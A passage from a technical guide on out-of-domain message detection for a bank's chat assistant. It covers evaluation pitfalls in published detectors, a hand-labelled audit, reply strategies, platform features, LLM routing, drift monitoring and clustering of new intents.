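On BANKING77, the dataset closest to the bank's situation, the readout does far better than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only in-domain messages. Li, Wang and colleagues trained the readout to separate in-domain messages from sample OOD messages, and they picked the layer by testing on more OOD samples. The readout's advantage therefore reflects having OOD examples at least as much as it reflects the method, and a builder who has none can't reproduce the results in the right-hand column.

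The advantage also depends on which examples the builder has. In a second experiment, with a fixed split of BANKING77 into 38 supported and 39 unsupported intents, the trained readout's AUROC fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 70%. The researchers attribute the weak results on this split to how similar the two sets of intents are. They also acknowledge that the readout's success depends on how well the sample OOD messages represent the real ones. Unrepresentative samples seem the likelier reason for a score below chance.

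Another of their tests shows why a threshold-free measure isn't enough. The in-domain texts were newsgroup posts and the OOD texts were sentence pairs from a reasoning test. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84%, but at the threshold for 5% false rejections it caught none of the OOD texts. This could happen, for example, if every OOD text scored higher than 84% of the posts but lower than the other 16%, since only the top 5% of posts exceed the threshold. The readout had a lower AUROC of 75% but caught 40% of the OOD texts.

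Sample OOD messages can improve the threshold as well as the score. The researchers compared the conformal threshold with one tuned on OOD examples. On film reviews, the conformal threshold rejected 4% of in-domain texts and caught every OOD one, while the tuned threshold rejected none and caught 95%. They prefer the conformal threshold because it comes with a guarantee. On these figures, though, the tuned threshold would be better for a service in which 5% of messages are OOD, because in every 10,000 messages it would miss about 23 more OOD messages but give 380 fewer customers a needless fallback.

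Across the five tests of that kind, the conformal threshold was set to allow a 5% false rejection rate, and the actual rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%. Small held-out sets would produce a spread of about that size.

### Hidden supervision

*SCOPE* explicitly describes its sample OOD messages as part of the method. In other work, OOD messages influence the result without appearing in the training data.

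Jin and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and other settings on validation data that included OOD messages, 200 of them for SNIPS and 1,292 for SearchSnippets. For the three datasets with held-out classes, the OOD messages in the validation and test sets came from the same classes, so the researchers tuned the detector on the same kinds of OOD message it would later face. A builder who uses 30 clusters because that number was best for SearchSnippets has no reason to expect the same benefit.

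Choosing the setting with the best measured result overstates its performance, even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries 12 settings with the same true AUROC, and chance shifts each measured value by about two points. The best of the 12 will look about three points better than it is.

Xu and colleagues picked the best single layer of BERT by its test results, which can greatly inflate the reported score. On the SST film reviews, with the embedding of BERT's start marker, the layers' AUROCs ranged from 62.6% to 92.7% and averaged 78%, which is what a builder should expect from a layer picked at random. The researchers also tuned a setting of their zero-shot baseline to give its best result, so that figure is optimistic too.

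Rashwan and colleagues set the threshold of their DROID system from in-domain validation messages only, to avoid leakage from OOD data. But they trained the classifier itself on intent labels and OOD examples, some made by blending the embeddings of two intents and others taken from general-knowledge questions. Their threshold rule is also puzzling. It picks the value that gives the highest accuracy on known intents, but rejecting a supported request can only lower that accuracy, so the rule taken literally gives no reason to choose a strict threshold. Their alternative, a quantile of the in-domain scores, makes more sense and is close to conformal calibration.

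Using OOD examples is good practice when a builder has them. The problem is only that a result obtained with them can't tell a builder without them what to expect. Someone reading a claim that a detector is "label-free" should therefore check the following:

1. Whether intent labels entered at any stage, including earlier fine-tuning of the encoder.
2. Whether OOD messages entered at any stage, including the choice of layer, clusters, stopping point or threshold.
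3. Whether any OOD messages used for tuning came from the same source as the ones in the test.
4. How many OOD messages the detector caught, and how many in-domain ones it rejected, at a threshold that the builder could have set.
5. What share of the test set was OOD.
6. Whether the test included both unsupported requests in familiar wording and supported requests in unfamiliar wording.
7. How much the results varied between random splits.

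The sixth check matters because a score can do well on one and badly on the other, as perplexity did. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* also offers a quick way to judge how hard a test is, which is to train a simple word-counting classifier on most of the test data, OOD texts included, and measure how well it does on the rest. This classifier separated film-review sentences from business reviews with an AUROC of 99.8%, so vocabulary alone is enough to tell them apart and a high score on that test proves little. It reached only 72% on news articles from unfamiliar categories.

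### A small hand-labelled audit

The bank can answer most of these questions for its own detector by reading a few hundred real messages. The work takes three steps:

1. Draw messages at random from live traffic, not from the collection used to build the detector.
2. Hide the detector's decisions, and have someone mark each message as supported or unsupported by the written definitions of the four actions. A second person should mark some of the same messages, since even Haptik's trained annotators often disagreed.
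3. Compare the marks with the detector's decisions, and work out π, c and r.

The sample size depends on the precision the bank wants. To estimate a share p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Measuring a false rejection rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 supported requests. Measuring what share of OOD messages the detector catches, to within ten points, takes up to 96 OOD messages. If 5% of traffic is OOD, finding 96 OOD messages means reading about 1,900 messages, which would take more than five hours at ten seconds each.

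Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately takes much less work. In the SNIPS example, the detector flags 1,285 of 10,000 messages. If the bank reads 200 of the flagged messages and finds that 74 are OOD, that is 37%, plus or minus 7 points, so the detector has caught about 475 OOD messages and falsely rejected about 810 requests. Suppose the bank then reads 300 of the 8,715 unflagged messages and finds no OOD ones. When a sample of n messages contains no OOD messages, their true share is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. Here that limit is 1%, so the detector has missed at most 87 OOD messages and caught at least about 85% of them. Reading all 500 messages takes under an hour and a half.

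These estimates are rough, and small samples tend to exaggerate the performance of whichever detector scored best. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes a correction that raises measured false alarm rates and lowers the AUROC accordingly, so that the figures are very likely to be conservative. It warns that the corrected values aren't necessarily more accurate. A bank could get much the same protection by comparing detectors on the pessimistic end of each range.

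A random sample will contain few of the messages that matter most, so the bank should also write a challenge set. It might include 50 unsupported banking requests, such as unfreezing a card or cancelling a transfer, and 50 supported ones in slang or with spelling mistakes. With 50 of each, each measured rate is accurate only to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to expose a detector that misses most near OOD requests or rejects most slang. These rates don't apply to real traffic, because staff chose the messages for their difficulty.

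The audit also works for a language model that returns only a label, since it uses the detector's decisions and not its scores. The bank will want to adjust any detector after seeing the results, and the messages it has read then become tuning data, like the validation sets in the published experiments. It should therefore set aside half of the marked messages before looking at any results, and use that half once, after fixing the final threshold.

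## Responding to flagged messages and monitoring the detector

When a detector flags a message, the assistant can decline and say what it supports, ask a clarifying question, offer the nearest supported action for the customer to confirm, or hand the conversation to a person. The right choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and how informative the score is about the message.

### Four ways to reply

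Declining works best when the reply tells the customer what to do next. *The Built-In FallbackIntent, PhoneNumber Slot (Beta), and Ordinal Slot (Beta)* (Viscuso, 2019) gives an example for Alexa skills, the add-on services for Amazon's voice assistant. When a user asks the travel-planning skill Plan My Trip about the weather in Chicago, it replies that it can't help with that but can look up flights, then asks where the user wants to go. Google Cloud's *Default intents* lists the preset reply "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?", which suits a garbled message but is a poor reply to "raise my card limit", because rewording the request won't make it work.

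A clarifying question suits a message that could fit several supported actions. AWS's *Amazon Lex now supports LLMs as the primary option* (2025), an announcement about Amazon's chatbot builder, gives the example "I need help with my flight". The bot asks whether the customer wants to check the flight's status, upgrade it or change it. According to AWS's *Resolve ambiguous user inputs with Intent Disambiguation*, developers can set the maximum number of options from two to five. If a bank customer writes "there's a problem with my card", the assistant could offer to freeze it or report it lost, but the list also needs "something else" for customers with a different problem, such as a failed payment.

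The assistant can also name one action and ask the customer to confirm it. Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, combines this with rephrasing. If the classifier is unsure, the bot asks the customer to confirm its best guess. If the customer answers "no", the bot asks them to reword the request, and if the classifier is still unsure, the bot asks them to confirm its new guess. A second "no" triggers a last resort, such as a transfer to a person. For money transfers, a button that shows the amount and the recipient is safer than a typed or spoken "yes". The Amazon Echo that sent out a couple's conversation had also misheard a spoken confirmation.

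People can handle requests that the assistant can't, but their time is expensive. A chatbot builder from Microsoft prompts the customer twice before passing them to a live agent. When nobody is available, the assistant can take a message. Rustagi, a software manager at Amazon, describes a bot that can't answer "How much did we spend last quarter", so it opens a ticket and asks for an email address so that an operator can reply later.

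The earlier cost calculation extends to questions. Let A be the cost of asking one, and assume that the customer's answer settles the matter. Acting still costs p × W on average and declining costs (1 − p) × F, so asking is cheapest when

A / W < p < 1 − A / F

The table uses the invented costs from earlier. The cost of asking a question is 0.3 for transfers and 1 for freezes. It is higher for freezes because a thief may be using the card in the meantime.

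| | Transfer money | Freeze a card |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the chance of OOD is below | 3% | 50% |
| Ask if it is between | 3% and 70% | 50% and 95% |
| Decline or hand over if it is above | 70% | 95% |

The assistant should therefore confirm most transfers, as many banks already do, and freeze a card without asking unless it is more likely than not that the customer wants something else.

To ask a clarifying question or ask for confirmation, the assistant needs a score for how well the message matches each action, for example from a zero-shot classifier, as well as a score for the whole domain. If two actions match about equally well, it can ask which one the customer wants. If a single action matches moderately well, it can ask the customer to confirm it. If no action matches, it can decline a question about sport and hand over a question about a declined card.

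### What the dialogue platforms provide

Most platforms combine a fallback category with a confidence threshold. Google Cloud's Dialogflow CX scores each intent from 0 to 1 and reports "no match" if none reaches the threshold. Amazon Lex keeps the intents that score below the threshold. In an AWS example, the threshold is 0.80 and three intents score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Lex lists the fallback first, followed by the three intents, which the builder could offer to the customer.

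Google Cloud and Microsoft also let builders add examples of unsupported requests that resemble supported ones. Microsoft's *None intent* gives the example "I want to buy a book", which a flight-booking assistant could mistake for a request to book a flight. Microsoft's evaluation tool does not apply the None threshold, so builders have to test separately how many customers the threshold would turn away.

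These platforms ask for labelled in-domain examples, although they rarely call them labels. A builder who types "I want pizza" under an "order food" intent has labelled that phrase. Google Cloud recommends at least 10 to 20 phrases per intent, or at least 40 to 80 for the bank. Dialogflow CX can also generate phrases from a description of the intent, though someone should review them. Lex can use a language model guided by names and descriptions, and AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* recommends self-explanatory names without additions such as "Dev" or "Test".

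Platforms differ more in how they treat unsupported messages:

| Platform | Examples of unsupported messages |
|---|---|
| Alexa skills | Optional; Amazon builds an OOD model from the skill's own intents and other sample data |
| Dialogflow CX | Recommended, but a very large number, such as 10,000, harms ordinary matching |
| Microsoft's None intent | Recommended |
| Amazon Lex | The fallback intent doesn't accept any |
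| ServiceNow | Builders mark messages "Not relevant" and the model trains on them |

The last entry comes from ServiceNow's *Irrelevance detection in NLU*, which also suggests that such messages make up about 10% of a test set. A test set of 200 would then contain only 20 of them, far too few to measure detection precisely, since a measured detection rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Cognigy's *Reject Intent* warns that its equivalent may struggle with complex or varied off-topic messages, a weakness Larson and colleagues also found in their extra out-of-scope category.

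### Sending only doubtful messages to a language model

A large language model identifies out-of-domain messages more accurately than most lightweight detectors, but it is slower. Many systems therefore use two stages, in which a small model handles the clear messages and passes the uncertain ones to a large model. Lex offers this as "Fallback mode", where the standard classifier processes every message and the language model takes over when the classifier's confidence falls below the threshold.

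*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* tests such a design at Telepathy Labs, a company whose assistant handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. It works as follows:

1. A DistilBERT classifier, already in use in the company's assistant, ranks the supported intents.
2. A clustering method called NNK-Means has learned a set of typical embeddings from the training messages. It rebuilds the new message's embedding from the closest of these, and the error is the uncertainty score.
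3. If the error is at or below the threshold, the assistant accepts the classifier's first choice.
4. If the error is above it, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters reads descriptions of the classifier's top three intents. It picks one of them or answers that none fits.

The researchers fine-tuned the large model without any OOD messages. They listed three wrong intents beside each supported message and made "out of scope" the correct answer. For the bank, one example would pair "freeze my card" with "check a balance", "transfer money" and "report a lost card". This method needs intent labels, but only five messages per intent.

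They tried three thresholds, which sent progressively more messages to the large model. The table shows results on Haptik's three chatbots. The second column gives the range across thresholds, and the last two columns use the threshold that sent the most messages to the large model.

| Chatbot | OOD messages sent to the large model | OOD messages caught | Supported messages given the right intent |
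|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress retailer | 84–98% | 84% | 76% |
| Supplement seller | 70–96% | 74% | 83% |
| Gaming company | 79–98% | 75% | 56% |

At that threshold the first stage passed nearly every OOD message to the large model, which made most of the misses. Sending it every message would not have helped, since average F1 over the three chatbots was 75.7% when the large model read everything and 76.1% when it read only the doubtful messages.

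On the company's own logs, fine-tuning mattered more than the threshold. With the fine-tuned model, F1 stayed between 85.0% and 85.7% regardless of how many messages the model received. With the same model before fine-tuning, F1 fell from 83.1% to 74.8% as its share of the messages grew. When the fine-tuned model processed every message, it detected 70% of OOD messages, but only 51% of its OOD flags were correct.

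The researchers measure cost only by the share of messages sent on and the size of the model, and the saving depends heavily on how many messages are OOD. At the gaming company, where about 72% of messages were OOD, sending on 79% of those means the large model processes more than half of all messages. A bank with few unsupported requests might send on one message in ten. At the price and speed that Rodrigues and Vas measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, that would cost about 2.5 cents per thousand messages, and nine in ten customers would avoid a wait of about a second.

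A builder without labels has to replace the DistilBERT classifier, because its embeddings were learned from labels and it also picks the shortlist of three intents. NNK-Means doesn't need labels, so the bank could run it, or a nearest-neighbour score, on embeddings from a frozen general-purpose encoder. The bank has only four intents, so the large model's prompt can include all the definitions without a shortlist. The researchers found that a model fine-tuned with the supplement seller's intent descriptions did about as well on the other two chatbots as one fine-tuned with those chatbots' own descriptions. The bank could therefore try fine-tuning on a public labelled collection and supplying its own definitions.

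This substitute is weaker on out-of-domain messages that resemble in-domain ones, where errors matter most. A label-free distance score rates "Why did the shop decline my card this morning?" as familiar, so the message would never reach the large model. It is safer to use the distance score only to filter out far OOD messages, which it detects well, and to send anything that might lead to a transfer to the large model. Messages that the distance score accepts still need another component, such as a small entailment model, to choose an action.

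### Noticing when the traffic changes

A detector may stop working within a few months because customers' needs and wording change. The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of messages it flags. A small increase can be due to chance, though, and someone who checks the share every day will eventually see an unusual value even if nothing has changed.

The sequential test that Li and colleagues built into *SCOPE* allows for constant checking. The builder fixes a baseline flag rate b, an alternative rate a that would be worth knowing about, and an accepted chance α of a false alarm. The evidence E starts at 1, and each message multiplies it by

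a / b if the detector flags the message

(1 − a) / (1 − b) if the detector accepts it

The alarm sounds when E reaches 1/α. With b = 5%, a = 20% and α = 5%, each flag multiplies the evidence by 4, each acceptance multiplies it by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, and the alarm sounds at 20. Suppose that the detector accepts six messages and then flags four:

| Messages so far | Latest decision | Evidence |
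|---|---|---|
| 6 | Accepted, like the first five | 0.36 |
| 7 | Flagged | 1.4 |
| 8 | Flagged | 5.7 |
| 9 | Flagged | 22.8 |
| 10 | Flagged | 91 |

The alarm sounds at the ninth message. If the flags had come first, it would have sounded at the third, and the evidence after ten messages would still be 91.

While the flag rate stays at the baseline, the evidence doesn't grow on average, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bank can therefore check the evidence after every message, for as long as it likes, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

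Three practical problems arise when a bank uses the test on live traffic. The first is that normal traffic includes some OOD messages, so the flag rate is above 5% even when nothing has changed. If 5% of messages are OOD and the detector catches 70% of them, it flags about 8% of all messages, and the limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 30%. The bank should use the flag rate from an ordinary period as its baseline.

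The alternative rate also affects which changes the test can detect. With a baseline of 5% and an alternative of 20%, the evidence tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 11%, so the test would probably miss a rise to 10%. With an alternative of 10%, the test could detect a smaller change, but more slowly.

Long quiet periods also delay the detection of later changes. After 1,000 messages at the baseline rate, the evidence is so close to zero that a jump to 20% would typically take about 700 more messages to trigger the alarm, compared with about 21 from a fresh start. The bank can restart the test every week, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at about 5%, but detection then takes about 50 messages instead of about 21.

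Li and colleagues ran the test on streams of held-out messages in random order. The figures here are for the Mahalanobis distance with a 5% false rejection budget.

| Stream | Messages flagged | Streams that triggered the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New film reviews from the same source | 5% | 1% |
| Translation texts sent to a film-review service | 100% | 100% |
| Unsupported banking requests | 18% | 76% |
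| Supported banking requests, reworded | 100% | 100% |

The third row is encouraging because the test usually detected a change even though the detector missed most of the individual messages. But each stream contained only one kind of message. If unsupported banking requests made up 10% of the bank's traffic and the detector flagged 18% of them, the overall flag rate would rise only from 5% to 6.3%, which the test would be unlikely to detect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic can also drift or react to the system's own decisions.

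The last row shows why someone has to read the messages after an alarm. Reading 20 or 30 recent flagged messages will usually reveal the cause. Customers may have a new need, as when the mattress retailer's customers began asking about deliveries in lockdown, and this may call for a new action. They may be wording old requests differently, perhaps because an advertisement gave the card a new nickname, and this may call for more in-domain examples. Or the feed may be faulty, for instance if a software update leaves formatting code in the text or a speech recogniser starts producing nonsense. This may call for repairing the feed and leaving the detector unchanged.

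A fall in the flag rate also deserves attention, because a broken detector may accept every message. The same test can detect a fall if its alternative rate is set below the baseline.

### Finding new intents among the flagged messages

Flagged messages show what customers want that the assistant doesn't offer. Viscuso points out that Alexa groups them under the fallback intent in a skill's request history, where developers can look for ideas for new features. Dialogflow CX suggests new intents from messages that matched no existing intent, as well as extra training phrases for existing intents.

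Such tools cluster messages. A builder could embed the flagged messages and run k-means, but this often puts short messages in the wrong group. Two methods from 2025 use a language model to improve the grouping.

LUMI, by Lin and colleagues, averages several generated labels into each message's embedding. It helped most on MTOP, a collection of assistant requests with 102 intents of very unequal size, where it raised the share of messages placed in the right group from 31% to 49% with a small encoder and the Gemma model. It helped much less on BANKING77, which has finely divided intents. Flagged messages are probably distributed as unevenly as MTOP's, with a few popular requests and many rare ones.

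Wang, Yang and Lin (2025), in *NILC*, use the language model more sparingly. Their method starts from k-means and then repeats two steps:

1. The language model reads about ten messages from each cluster and writes one sentence that summarises them. The embedding of this sentence becomes a second centre for the cluster. Messages move to the cluster whose two centres fit them best, with a penalty for resembling the summary of a neighbouring cluster.
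2. The method picks about ten messages whose cluster is most uncertain, and the language model rewrites them more clearly. "Confusion regarding laziness" becomes a question about laziness in functional programming languages such as Haskell. The method keeps the new version only if it fits a cluster better than the original did.

This method takes about 87 language model calls per round to group the 13,083 messages in BANKING77, which has 77 intents. The table gives the share of messages placed in the right group. The last column is for a version that also had labels for a small part of the messages.

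| Collection | Best earlier method without labels | NILC without labels | NILC with a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 77% | 78% | 92% |
| BANKING77 | 55% | 59% | 81% |
| StackOverflow | 69% | 77% | 87% |
| Questions about COVID-19 | 57% | 69% | 85% |

The COVID-19 collection most resembles a sudden new need and is also the smallest, with 1,745 messages. A few labels helped far more than the better clustering did, especially on banking requests, so the bank could group the flagged messages, label some of them, and then run the clustering again.

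Both studies overstate what a bank would get, because the researchers gave the clustering the true number of intents and every message belonged to one. A bank's flagged messages also include stray chat and supported requests that the detector rejected by mistake. Someone needs to read the groups and decide what each one means. With invented numbers, a week's 200 flagged messages might divide like this:

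| Group | Messages | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to raise a card limit | 40 | Consider a new action |
| Questions about declined payments | 35 | Send these to a person or a help page |
| Requests to freeze a card, in slang | 20 | Add them to the in-domain examples |
| Unrelated messages | 105 | Nothing |

Unsupported requests that the detector accepts won't appear in any of these groups, but confirmation questions reveal some of them. When a customer answers "no" to "Do you want to freeze your card?", their message was probably not a request to freeze a card. The messages that led to such answers may include a new request that is becoming popular. The bank could also cluster a sample of the messages that led to each action.

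### Refitting after each new intent

Adding an intent changes what counts as in-domain, so the old detector is out of date. Suppose the bank adds support for mortgage questions, which grow to 10% of supported messages, and the old detector rejects half of them. If it still rejects 5% of the rest, the false rejection rate rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

Adding the new messages to the stored examples fixes this but also moves the boundary for other requests. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the known messages were at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, and an unsupported message at 6 was 3 away from its nearest neighbour. If the bank adds an intent whose messages centre on 7, that distance falls to about 1, so a detector with a threshold of 2 would stop flagging the message. Similarly, adding support for "unfreeze a card" could make "cancel my card" look more familiar.

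Examples of unsupported messages can also become outdated, so Google Cloud advises reviewing them regularly. It describes an assistant whose builder lists "international calling" as unsupported to avoid confusion with international travel. If the builder later adds an intent for international calling, the old example will stop customers from reaching it. Alexa avoids part of this problem by regenerating its OOD model whenever the developer rebuilds the skill.

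When the bank adds an intent, it should therefore:

1. Write a definition of the new action and revise the neighbouring ones, including any exclusions such as "not cancel or unfreeze".
2. Remove newly supported requests from its OOD examples, and re-mark them in its audit and challenge sets.
3. Add checked messages for the new action, then refit the score. Automatically adding every message that the detector accepts would gradually teach it to accept its own mistakes.
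4. Set the threshold again on held-out messages that include the new action.
5. Run the old and new detectors on the same recent messages and read the ones on which they disagree.
6. Measure a new baseline flag rate and restart the sequential test, because its guarantee applies only to a fixed detector and threshold.
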